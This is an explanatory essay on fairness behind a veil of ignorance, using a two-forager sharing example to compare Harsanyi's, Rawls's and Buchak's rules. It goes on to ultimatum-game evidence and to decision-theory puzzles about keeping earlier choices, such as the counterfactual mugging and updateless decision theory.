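# Fairness behind a veil of ignorance and the choices of one's earlier self

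## The claim, and the ideas needed to follow it

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in moral and political philosophy. A person who wants to judge how a society ought to divide its goods imagines not knowing which member of that society they are, and asks what division they would then choose. Buying fire insurance is a similar choice, except that the ignorance is real, because no householder knows whose house will burn. Some economists and philosophers use this similarity to explain why people share and judge fairly. They think norms of sharing are roughly the bargains that selfish people would make before learning their luck, and that the habit of judging fairly grew out of the habit of keeping such bargains. This account combines claims that are much better established than others, and a small example helps to separate them.

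### Two foragers

Suppose two people forage separately. Each day one of them brings home 16 units of food and the other brings home nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one who finds food. The food does not keep overnight. The good a person gets from a meal, their utility, is the square root of the amount eaten, so 16 units give a utility of 4, 8 units give 2.83, and no food gives 0.

If each keeps what they find, each has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If they agree always to halve the catch, each eats 8 units a day and gets 2.83. So in the morning both prefer the agreement for entirely selfish reasons. By evening, one of them has 16 units and would lose 1.17 by sharing, getting 2.83 instead of 4.

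Economists call the morning's judgement *ex ante* (before the agent learns how the uncertainty has turned out) and the evening's judgement *ex post* (after). The lucky forager's tastes have not changed during the day, but learning that she was lucky makes her disagree with her earlier self, the person she was before she knew.

Halving is only one of the deals open to them. The utilities for several others are as follows.

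| Lucky forager hands over | Lucky one's utility, ex post | Unlucky one's utility, ex post | Each one's average, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 unit | 3.87 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 4 units | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| 8 units | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 12 units | 2.00 | 3.46 | 2.73 |

The equal split is best ex ante, but more than half of the gain comes from transferring the first unit. The giver loses 0.13 from that transfer, and the hungry one gains 1.00.

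In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Binmore (2007) describes such a pair, whom he calls Adam and Eve. They bargain behind what he calls a *veil of uncertainty*, meaning that each must settle the terms without knowing who will be the lucky one. The numbers above only illustrate his argument.

### Why the split is worth having

Two ideas carry the arithmetic. One is expected utility, the standard theory of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, for an act A with possible outcomes o,

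EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

and the advice is to pick the act with the highest total. For "keep what you find" the sum is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of what an agent prefers, with no assumption that the agent prefers only its own comfort. A parent who would rather feed a child than eat has a utility function like anyone else.

The other idea is diminishing returns, which means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli argued for it in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly buy the ticket, but a pauper cannot. It offers both men the same money at the same odds, so the money must be worth different amounts to them. The square-root utility function has diminishing returns. In the morning, each forager therefore values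 a gamble that yields 8 units on average no more highly than a guaranteed 4 units, because both have an expected utility of 2.

The self-interested case for sharing depends on the shape of that curve. If utility equalled the amount of food, keeping and halving would both be worth 8 ex ante, and neither forager would have a reason to make an agreement. If a person needed 10 units to survive the night, halving would kill both foragers while keeping would save one, so two selfish foragers would agree in advance *not* to share. The argument therefore holds only for particular goods in particular conditions. It applies better to meat, which arrives in large, irregular amounts and rots, than to goods that arrive steadily and don't spoil.

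### From one's own luck to someone else's place

In a second version of the story, one villager has inherited the good valley and will have 16 units every day of his life, while his neighbour has bare rock and will have nothing. A third person, asked to judge the arrangement fairly, imagines having an even chance of being either of them. The calculation is the same as the foragers', giving 2 for leaving things alone and 2.83 for an equal division. But neither villager faces any risk, and under an equal division the heir would lose 1.17 every day, with no bad days of his own on which the division would help him.

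This is the veil of ignorance, and it has two versions. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out, the parties choose principles for their society without knowing their class, wealth, race, gender, talents or even their own values. The veil in the economist John Harsanyi's version hides less, because the chooser knows everything about everybody except which of them he is. Rawls and Harsanyi drew different conclusions about what people would choose behind the veil. The calculation for the two villagers follows Harsanyi in giving each position an equal chance and taking the average.

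That calculation requires comparing utility between people, a problem the foragers don't face. Each forager compares 2.83 with 2 on her own scale, but the judge in the village has to weigh the heir's utility against the neighbour's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if utility measures an individual's preferences, there are no preferences spanning two people that would determine how to convert one person's utility into the other's. Expected utility theory lets anyone double all their utilities, or add 7 to each, without changing any of their choices, so different people's utilities have no common unit.

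### The claim in three parts

One part of the claim is that the insurance choice and the impartial choice have the same form. Both use a weighted average of utilities. In the insurance choice, the weights are the probabilities of one's own possible futures, while in the impartial choice they are one's imagined chances of being each person. This is close to a mathematical observation, and economists have used it for decades. *Introduction to inequality and risk* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2012) traces the connection between the two subjects to the September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, in which separate articles on inequality and on risk both dealt with comparing distributions of a single variable.

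People do not necessarily choose alike in the two settings just because the problems have the same form. The questionnaire experiment *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) compared how respondents ranked money payoffs in a risky situation with how they ranked distributions of income among people, and found systematic differences that held across cultural backgrounds. In *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, too, respondents' rankings depended on which of the two contexts the questionnaire presented.

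A second part of the claim is that evolution or culture has given people norms that match what self-interested parties would have agreed to ex ante. This doesn't require any actual agreement. Genes that dispose their carriers to share can spread because sharers starve less often, and customs can spread because people copy neighbours who do well. This part of the claim can be tested. If it is true, people should, for instance, share goods that depend on luck more than goods that depend mostly on effort.

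The boldest part of the claim is that the human ability to judge from behind a veil of ignorance developed out of the ability to bargain over one's own uncertain future. Binmore defends this, and regards the parallel between insurance pacts and Rawls's original position as "no accident". One can accept the formal likeness and the fit while rejecting this account of where the ability came from. Robert Sugden, an economist who commented on Binmore's lecture, thinks that drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they have learned to expect it of each other, and that they come to see breaches as unfair for the same reason. If he is right, their sense of fairness can be explained without an imagined bargain.

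### Three gaps

The most obvious difference is that the forager's uncertainty is real, while that of the heir to the good valley is imagined. She agrees because she may go hungry tomorrow. He knows that he is not his neighbour and never will be, so he needs a motive other than self-interest to take the exercise seriously.

The odds also differ. Harsanyi's veil stipulates an equal chance of being each person, whereas real foragers have some idea of their own chances, and one of them may well be the better hunter. The more often she expects to be the lucky one, the less an equal split offers her, and past a certain point her selfish morning judgement turns against it. Impartial choice with equal odds makes no allowance for her better chances, but a norm that tracked real self-interest ex ante would presumably give her more than half, or at least have some trouble holding her to half.

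The remaining problem is that, by evening, the lucky forager would gladly forget the agreement both wanted in the morning. A householder who has paid for fire insurance can sue the company if it refuses to pay out. The foragers have no courts or police, so they need some other reason to keep the deal, and it takes a little game theory to see what that reason could be.

### Keeping the deal without a court

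An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can be better off without somebody else being worse off. In the evening, any division of the 16 units is efficient, even 16 and 0, because whatever one forager gains the other must give up. The hungry forager therefore can't use efficiency to argue for a share. In the morning, an understanding that each will keep what they find is not efficient, since both would gain by agreeing to share instead.

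However, the fact that an outcome is efficient gives no reason to expect the foragers to reach it. To predict what players will do, game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans, one for each player, in which each plan is a best reply to the others. Suppose the pair will forage together for one day only, and each must plan either to share if lucky or to keep. Before they know their luck, two sharers can each expect a payoff of 2.83, and two keepers can each expect 2. A keeper paired with a sharer can expect 3.41, since she eats 16 units if she is lucky and 8 if she isn't, while the sharer can expect 1.41. Keeping is therefore the best reply whatever the other forager plans. The only equilibrium is for both to keep, although both would prefer that both share. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

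Binmore points out that a process that keeps shifting behaviour towards higher payoffs can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. This is true of both deliberate reasoning and natural selection, where the payoffs are offspring, so it applies even if foragers don't calculate their payoffs. Any sharing norm that evolution has left in place for long should therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that every party keeps to it out of its own interest.

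Sharing can survive because the foragers meet again. A *repeated game* is the same interaction played repeatedly by players who can react to what happened earlier. Suppose each forager follows the plan "share when lucky, as long as the other has always done so; after any refusal, never share again". A lucky forager who refuses gains 1.17 that evening, but from the next day on she averages 2 a day instead of 2.83, a loss of 0.83. If she cares enough about future days, she does better by sharing.

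The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalises the point. It applies to players who are sufficiently patient, expect to go on meeting, and can see what the others do. Without any outside authority, such players can sustain, as a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, any outcome of the one-day game that gives each player at least what that player could secure if the others did their worst. For the foragers that minimum is 2, because the worst the other can do is withhold.

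The theorem permits many equilibria for patient foragers, including halving the catch, handing over a single unit, and never sharing at all. Requiring efficiency doesn't narrow the choice much. Suppose Adam eats 10 units every day and Eve 6, whoever made the catch. Their utilities are 3.16 and 2.45, both better than 2, and no other deal is better for both. The same is true of any fixed division that gives each of them between 4 and 12 units. So although Adam and Eve both want insurance, they may still disagree about which of these deals to choose.

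Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*, and driving is the usual example. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, so a country needs some way to settle on one. Binmore proposes that fairness is how humans make such choices. If he is right, a fairness norm only picks one of the deals that people could keep to anyway, which is a narrower role than moral philosophers tend to give it. In the forager example, symmetry points to 8 units each only because the two foragers have the same odds and the same appetite.

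### How people divide a sum of money

Experimenters' favourite test of fairness is the *ultimatum game*, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money. The proposer offers part of it to a second player, the responder, who is usually an anonymous stranger. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

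The game has many Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder will accept no less than half and the proposer offers half, each is making a best reply to the other. But reasoning backwards from the last move leaves only one kind of outcome. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this should offer the least possible.

People don't behave this way in experiments. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, bring together the results of several meta-analyses. The average offer is 41.5% of the money, and the most common offer is exactly half. Fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. Responders' minimum acceptable offer averages 27.1%, and they reject 16% of offers. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen,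 2004), found a similar average offer of 40% and the same rejection rate of 16%.

This applies fairly directly to the foragers, because a proposer already knows her role when she makes an offer, like the self who decides in the evening. If the two players had bargained before the draw, with diminishing returns and an even chance of either role, their earlier selves would have agreed on half, which is the most common offer.

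That match is weak evidence, because a proposer may offer half for fear of being refused. According to Schank and Miller, rejections fall roughly in a straight line, from very frequent at the lowest offers to very rare at half. Suppose the line ran exactly from certain rejection at zero to certain acceptance at half. A proposer who offered 10% would then keep 90% of the money one time in five, for an average of 18%. Offering 40% would bring her 48% on average, and offering half would bring her 50%, the most she could get, so a perfectly selfish proposer would offer half.

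Experimenters can remove the fear of refusal by removing the right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into the *dictator game*. In 1994, Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games and found significantly smaller offers in the dictator game, so at least some of the generosity in the ultimatum game comes from that fear. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* starts from this result.

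The responders' behaviour is harder to explain away. According to the same meta-analysis, most of them reject offers of 20% or less, giving up real money to leave a stranger with nothing. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world, while proposers' did not.

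## What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

What people would agree on behind a veil of ignorance depends on how a rational person chooses when she doesn't know which position she will occupy, and the main theorists of the veil disagree about that. Two policies for a society of two people illustrate the disagreement. Policy X gives the two people utilities of 4 and 4, and policy Y gives them 9 and 2.

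### The impartial observer

Economists treated the choice of a fair distribution as a gamble well before Rawls wrote about the veil of ignorance. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) proposed to infer how much people value extra income from the risks they accept and refuse, and connected this with how a society should distribute income. Hammond (2013) recounts in *Extending the Original Position* that Vickrey later described a would-be immigrant who has an equal chance of having the circumstances of each member of the society she joins.

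Harsanyi published the same device in 1953, independently of Vickrey, and extended it in 1955. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) explains it with the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official. That is only a personal preference. It would become a moral one, in Harsanyi's sense, if he compared the two systems as though he had the same chance of occupying every position in each. He has to try to disregard his wealth, though he need not forget it.

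If the society has n members with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, each position has a probability of 1/n, and the observer's expected utility is

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

This is the members' average utility, so a rational observer ranks societies by their averages. She picks policy Y, which averages 5.5, over X, which averages 4. Economists call this result the impartial observer theorem. Many utilitarians have preferred to maximise the sum of utilities, which gives the same ranking when the population is fixed. The two methods can rank population policies differently, because an extra person with a modestly good life raises the sum but may lower the average. Harsanyi thought the average was far better for judging such policies.

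His 1955 paper also contains a route to a similar formula with no veil in it, the aggregation theorem. Suppose that every member's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility theory, and that society's ranking of lotteries fits it too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well. Then the social value of a lottery can depend only on the expected utilities that the members get from it. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each member's expected utility lands halfway between its values for the two, and so does society's. A social value that always moves halfway when the members' utilities do must be a straight-line function of them. Apart from a constant, therefore,

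W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

The proof does not establish that the weights a₁ to aₙ are equal. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that everyone gets a vote, but some votes may count for more than others. Equal weights need a further assumption, which in the observer theorem is the assumption of equal odds.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The impartial observer has to compare utilities between people, but the aggregation theorem doesn't require such comparisons. Doubling all of one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves W unchanged, so the weights alone don't show how much each person counts.

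Vickrey's immigrant avoids part of the difficulty by rating other people's circumstances according to her own tastes. But Hammond imagines a devoted cricket fan and a devoted baseball fan, one of whom must sit through the other's game. An observer who judges both outings by her own liking for sport is not putting herself in either fan's place. Harsanyi's observer therefore takes on the other person's tastes along with their circumstances. Harsanyi (1975) says in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that one has to ask whether students like fish to judge whether it is fair to feed their dormitory largely on fish. He thinks such comparisons make sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Anyone with another person's biology and life history would presumably have that person's utility function.

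This still leaves the scales undetermined, as Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968. A person's choices don't fix the scale of her utilities, so we can triple those of the second person in the example. Policy X now gives 4 and 12, an average of 8, while Y gives 9 and 6, an average of 7.5. The observer switches from Y to X although nobody's preferences have changed. Hammond shows that a suitable choice of scales could make any individual a dictator over a finite set of options.

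Hammond's remedy is to have the observer also rank lotteries with unequal odds, such as a 70% chance of being one person and a 30% chance of being the other. Her answers fix the relative scales, but only for her. Another observer might answer differently, unless Harsanyi is right about the common psychology and both observers know enough to apply it.

### Rawls and the worst position

Rawls hides more from the parties. They don't know who they are or what the odds are, so they can't calculate an average. He argues that they would follow the *maximin* rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst position has 4 under X and 2 under Y, so they choose X. For a whole society this becomes Rawls's *difference principle*, which judges institutions by how the least advantaged fare. He gives equal basic liberties priority over this principle. He also measures advantage in "primary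 goods" such as income, opportunity and the social bases of self-respect, so the utilities in the example stand in for his measure.

Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only under three conditions, which Buchak (2017) sets out in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. The parties can't assign probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and every other option might leave them far below that minimum.

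Someone who hardly cared about gains above 4 would rate the better position under Y below 9, perhaps at 4.5. Y would then average 3.25 and lose to X even by Harsanyi's formula. More generally, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) argue in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that, given Rawls's specific assumptions, averaging with equal odds very plausibly leads to the same choices as maximin, as Rawls acknowledged.

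In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defends the standard with reasons that don't depend on the rule. One of his reasons, which Buchak reports, concerns what a society can ask its members to accept. Under Policy Y, the person with 2 has to accept her position because her loss lets someone else gain more. Rawls considered this an extreme psychological demand. The difference principle also leaves some people with less than they might have, but he thought they could accept this more easily because they are already more fortunate.

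In one of the cases Harsanyi gave in reply, a New Yorker is choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago, which she would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the Chicago job. Rawls can answer that his conditions for using maximin don't hold here, because she has a fair idea of the odds.

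Harsanyi's examples about distribution are harder to set aside. For example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi would treat the patient who can recover fully, and thought this was the common-sense choice. Rawls responded that he meant the principle for large-scale institutions, not for a doctor's decisions. In a postscript, Harsanyi pointed out that a country deciding which kinds of patient should get scarce medical resources faces the same question for hundreds of thousands of people.

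Harsanyi also denied that the parties could do without probabilities. Someone who must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if he loses acts as though she thought the result she bet on at least as likely as the other. In the same way, parties who follow maximin act as though they were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such odds. Rawls had argued that a party could more easily justify a cautious choice to her descendants. Harsanyi replied that every descendant except the worst-off could complain that an ancestor had given the worst-off undue priority.

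The argument from bets is strong if the parties only have to choose rationally for themselves. It has less force against someone who withholds the odds from the parties for moral reasons, and Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, reads Rawls as doing this. According to Moehler, the model without probabilities represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while the model with equal odds represents an ideal of impersonality. If this is right, decision theory alone can't settle which veil to use.

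### Between the average and the minimum

Buchak proposes a rule that lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. The chooser starts from the utility she is sure of and adds the possible improvement on it, giving that improvement a weight that may differ from its probability. With two equally likely positions,

value = lower utility + r(½) × (higher utility − lower utility).

r(½) is the weight she puts on a benefit that has a one-half chance of occurring. A weight of ½ gives ordinary expected utility, and a weight of 0 gives maximin. Policy X is worth 4 whatever the weight. Policy Y is worth 2 + 7r(½), which exceeds 4 only if r(½) is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29.

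| Rule | Policy X (4 and 4) | Policy Y (9 and 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, r(½) = 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | Y |
| Mild caution, r(½) = 0.4 | 4 | 4.8 | Y |
| Stronger caution, r(½) = 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | X |
| Maximin, r(½) = 0 | 4 | 2 | X |

The third row corresponds to r(p) = p², which Buchak uses to illustrate a cautious chooser.

To decide how cautious the parties should be, Buchak considers how people should choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would help a pulled muscle a little. The acquaintance could reasonably pick either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks someone choosing for him should pick ice. More generally,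 she thinks people should choose for others with the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the parties behind the veil do the same, they will give extra weight to the worse off without ignoring anyone else.

Buchak doesn't say where reasonable caution ends, so her theory doesn't settle the choice between X and Y until someone supplies a number. She cites a study in which people ranking distributions of health gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, though most were far less cautious about risks to themselves. With two people, a five-to-one ratio makes r(½) equal to 1/6, which favours X. These rankings don't show what people choose when an experimenter puts them behind a veil.

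Other assumptions about the odds lead to other principles. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, supposes that the parties have some idea of their chances without being sure of them. He compares a fair coin with one that has either two heads or two tails. Given the evidence, heads is as likely as tails for both coins, but many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. He uses this dislike of unknown chances to derive an egalitarian principle that differs from Harsanyi's, Rawls's and Buchak's. He also allows that readers may conclude that the veil argument is too sensitive to subtle modelling choices to settle debates about distribution. The small example supports this conclusion, since moving r(½) from 0.25 to 0.3 reverses the choice.

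Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak using odds at all when the parties are choosing basic principles for a society. Even with an equal chance of being each person, they can't work out their chance of being rich unless they know how many rich people there will be, and that number depends on the principle they choose. Suppose policy Y produced nine people at 2 for every one at 9. Its average would fall to 2.7, and Harsanyi's observer would switch to X. Rawls's parties don't need to know how many people would be at each level, because the minimum under Y is 2 in either case.

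Weithman doubts that anyone could predict the size of each class in a society that maximises average utility. The parties would have to know what wages it takes to fill the necessary jobs, which depends on how different people trade income against leisure, how much they envy one another, and where imperfect labour markets happen to settle.

In a 2023 article, Buchak had already asked what would follow if the parties knew facts such as the size of each class. She saw no reason to hide from them that, say, 60% of the population will be upper-class, because knowing this doesn't help anyone favour themselves. Weithman answers that the veil has to do more than keep the parties impartial. Class sizes depend on a society's culture, technology and imbalances of power, some of which may be unjust. If the parties take those facts as given when they choose their principles, nobody can use the principles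 to criticise the facts.

He limits the objection to the basic structure of society and leaves open whether Buchak's method suits narrower questions, such as how to allocate scarce medical resources. Within that scope, the objection also counts against Harsanyi's observer, because she needs the same numbers. It doesn't apply to the two foragers, who can learn their odds by counting good and bad days.

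### Why a veil alone does not favour equality

Suppose two people must agree how to split 1 unit of money into shares s and 1 − s, and each has an even chance of getting either share. If utility equals money, each expects

½s + ½(1 − s) = ½,

whatever s is. They have no reason to prefer an equal split to 90/10, or even to giving everything to one of them. With the foragers' square-root utility, an equal split is worth 0.71 to each and a 90/10 split is worth 0.63. Only the shape of the utility curve has changed, so diminishing returns account for the preference. If returns increased, with utility equal to the square of the money, 90/10 would be worth 0.41 and an equal split 0.25. The same veil would then favour inequality.

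A cautious chooser can prefer an equal split even when utility equals money. The 90/10 split is worth 0.1 under maximin and 0.3 to Buchak's chooser with r(½) = 0.25. An equal split is worth 0.5 in both cases. But this caution is an additional assumption about how people choose, and it doesn't follow from their not knowing who they are.

Diminishing returns are not enough to make Harsanyi's observer favour equal shares either. She favours them only among people who benefit equally from them. If one person's utility is √x and the other's is 2√x, the average is highest when the second gets four-fifths of the money. Harsanyi accepted such conclusions. In another of his cases against Rawls, society can either teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or give a severely disabled person training that would help very little. Harsanyi would fund the mathematics. His observer is impartial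 because she counts everyone's utility equally, but she can still favour very unequal shares and, as policy Y shows, unequal utilities. Binmore, who starts from a similar bargain, thinks that whether its outcome is utilitarian or egalitarian depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

### Chances for people and chances of being people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that applies to both of Harsanyi's theorems. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that can't be divided. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. Society can give it to Ann, or it can toss a coin. Average utility is ½ either way, so Harsanyi's formula rates the options equally. But many people would think the coin toss fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

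Expected utility theory rules out that preference. If society is indifferent between Ann's having the good and Ben's having it, it must also be indifferent between either result and any lottery over the two. Diamond concluded that society's preferences need not obey this part of the theory. The coin toss gives Ann and Ben equal chances ex ante, although ex post one of them has the good and the other has nothing, just as when society gives it to Ann outright. Harsanyi's average depends only on the final results, and Diamond thought that people's chances mattered as well.

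A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair toss is perhaps better than being passed over, in which case the example's utilities should reflect the difference. This saves the formula, but it assumes the fairness that the formula was supposed to explain. A defender can also reply that an observer behind the veil, who might be either person, has a half chance of getting the good under both options, so she has no selfish reason to want the coin toss. This second reply assumes that a half chance of being Ann is worth the same as a half chance, as Ben, of winning the toss. But the actual Ben has a chance of getting the good only if there is a toss.

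The same difficulty affects every use of the impartial observer, since the heir to the good valley has no chance of turning out to be his neighbour. In Hammond's technical account of the problem, the utility function that a person's choices reveal covers only lotteries in which she remains herself, so it does not determine how she would rank being somebody else.

Harsanyi's appeal to common psychological laws does not fully answer this. Those laws may explain why someone with the neighbour's upbringing would have the neighbour's preferences, but an upbringing can cause a person's preferences without being something she has preferences about. John Broome and Serge-Christophe Kolm debated that distinction in the 1990s. Rawls had a related complaint about utilitarianism, which Weithman summarises as applying to a whole society a principle of choice that suits one person. Someone who gives up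 a benefit now for a larger one later receives the larger benefit herself, but the person with 2 under policy Y gets nothing from the other person's 9.

In a footnote, Harsanyi allows another defense of the equal odds, that they may simply express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. Nobody then has to believe in a real chance of being someone else, and the objection loses much of its force. But this builds concern for others into the odds instead of deriving it from self-interest, which weakens the comparison with insurance, where the odds are a matter of fact.

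### When the choice affects who will exist

Another puzzle arises when the parties' choice determines who will exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider a first generation that can either save, which brings a richer second generation into existence, or save nothing and leave no descendants. Behind a veil, its members know that they exist and that the second generation will exist only if they choose to save, so they can work out that they are the first. Since saving would make them worse off, they choose to save nothing.

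The 2025 proposal is that the parties should treat their choice as evidence of which principle their society follows, rather than as what makes society follow it. They also assume that every generation complies with the same just principle. Choosing to save is then good news, because it suggests that any earlier generations saved for them. They can no longer infer that they come first, and each has a selfish reason to favour saving.

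Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that such parties would weight the average utility in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability. In one of their cases, a generation that doesn't save has a utility of 5 for certain. If it saves, it has a utility of 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist with a utility of 13. The average is 7 if the second generation exists and 1 if it doesn't. The expected average from saving is therefore 4, which is less than 5, so the parties would not save.

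The proposal depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act an agent would be most pleased to learn they will perform. Causal decision theory, its main rival, recommends the act the agent expects to cause the best outcome. Parties who followed causal decision theory and believed their choice had no effect on society would have no preference among the principles.

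## Keeping to a choice made before the facts were known

A choice made behind a veil of ignorance has little effect unless people stand by it once they know who they are. Suppose two foragers agree in the morning to share whatever they find. The one who finds more has an ordinary reason to keep the agreement if she expects to meet the other again. Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent would carry out the policy that looked best before the facts were known, even if nobody had promised anything and nobody could punish a refusal. If they are right, a rich person might have a self-interested reason to help a poor stranger, because she would have favored such help before knowing which of the two she would be.

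### Plans that outlast the news

Philosophers call an agent *dynamically consistent* if it carries out the plans it makes. People often fail at this because their preferences shift over time. Someone may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, and then take the $100 when the year is up. The forager's tastes stay the same, but once she knows she was lucky, she no longer considers the possibility of an evening with nothing.

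The forager can also be consistent without sharing, though. Philosophers call a chooser *sophisticated* if she predicts what she will want later and makes only plans she will then want to carry out. A sophisticated forager foresees that she would keep the food, so she never plans to share it. She breaks no plan, but she averages 2 a day instead of the 2.83 she could have had by sharing. A *resolute* chooser adopts the better plan and sticks to it.

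A commenter on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* pointed out that sophisticated choice counts as consistent in this sense. Wei Dai replied with a stricter test, which an agent passes only if it would keep its method of deciding when given the chance to rewrite it. The sophisticated forager fails that test because in the morning she would choose to turn herself into a sharer.

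### The counterfactual mugging

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment that removes every ordinary reason for keeping to the earlier choice. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and tells you that the coin landed tails.

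| Your policy if asked | After tails | After heads | Average ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. You will also never meet Omega again, so paying cannot improve how it treats you later.

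The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If Omega is right with probability q whichever policy you follow, paying averages ½ × (−100) + ½ × q × 10,000, and refusing averages ½ × (1 − q) × 10,000. Paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

People who follow causal or evidential decision theory would still refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails. Paying would not change how the coin landed or earn anyone $10,000, so a causal reasoner sees only the loss of $100. An evidential reasoner would take her own payment as a sign that Omega would have rewarded her after heads, but she already knows that the coin landed tails, so she will not receive that reward.

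The two theories disagree at an earlier stage, when Omega has examined the reasoner and made its prediction but she hasn't yet seen the coin. A causal reasoner refuses to commit herself to paying, because committing can no longer affect the prediction. An evidential reasoner still agrees to pay, since her agreement is a sign that Omega predicted it. The causal reasoner would also have agreed if someone had asked her before Omega examined her.

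One commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying feel natural with an example. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery, and one of the two will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would presumably pay Bob back. Other commenters replied that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth having, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person to reimburse him. So the example includes the ordinary reasons for paying that Nesov had removed.

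The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this way of judging choices. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, using a case with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds a million dollars if a predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. Whatever you see in the boxes, you get $1,000 more by taking both, and Schwarz thinks this is the rational choice. He grants that people who take only one box mostly leave as millionaires, but he thinks this shows that the predictor rewards irrational choices. He would probably say the same about the mugging: people who pay are lucky to be that kind of person, but paying is still a mistake.

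One can accept much of this and still pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends the same acts as Yudkowsky and Soares but explains them as something like cooperation with one's past self. The forager who shares in the evening would be acting out of loyalty to the person she was that morning. This is a more modest claim than saying that logic compels her to share, but it is also easier to reject, since someone who feels no loyalty to her past self has made no error in reasoning.

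### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

In August 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory that justifies paying Omega without appealing to loyalty. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and observations and whose output is its decision. Dai asked which outputs such a program should give. The theory later became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

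McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later version of the rule as a formula. Let f be a policy, meaning a complete list of which output to give for each possible input. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways events could unfold, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest total before it takes any account of its input. When the input X arrives, it does whatever f\* prescribes for X. In the mugging, "pay if asked" scores 4,950 and "refuse if asked" scores 0. The news that the coin landed tails tells the agent which line of its policy to read, but it doesn't reopen the choice of policy.

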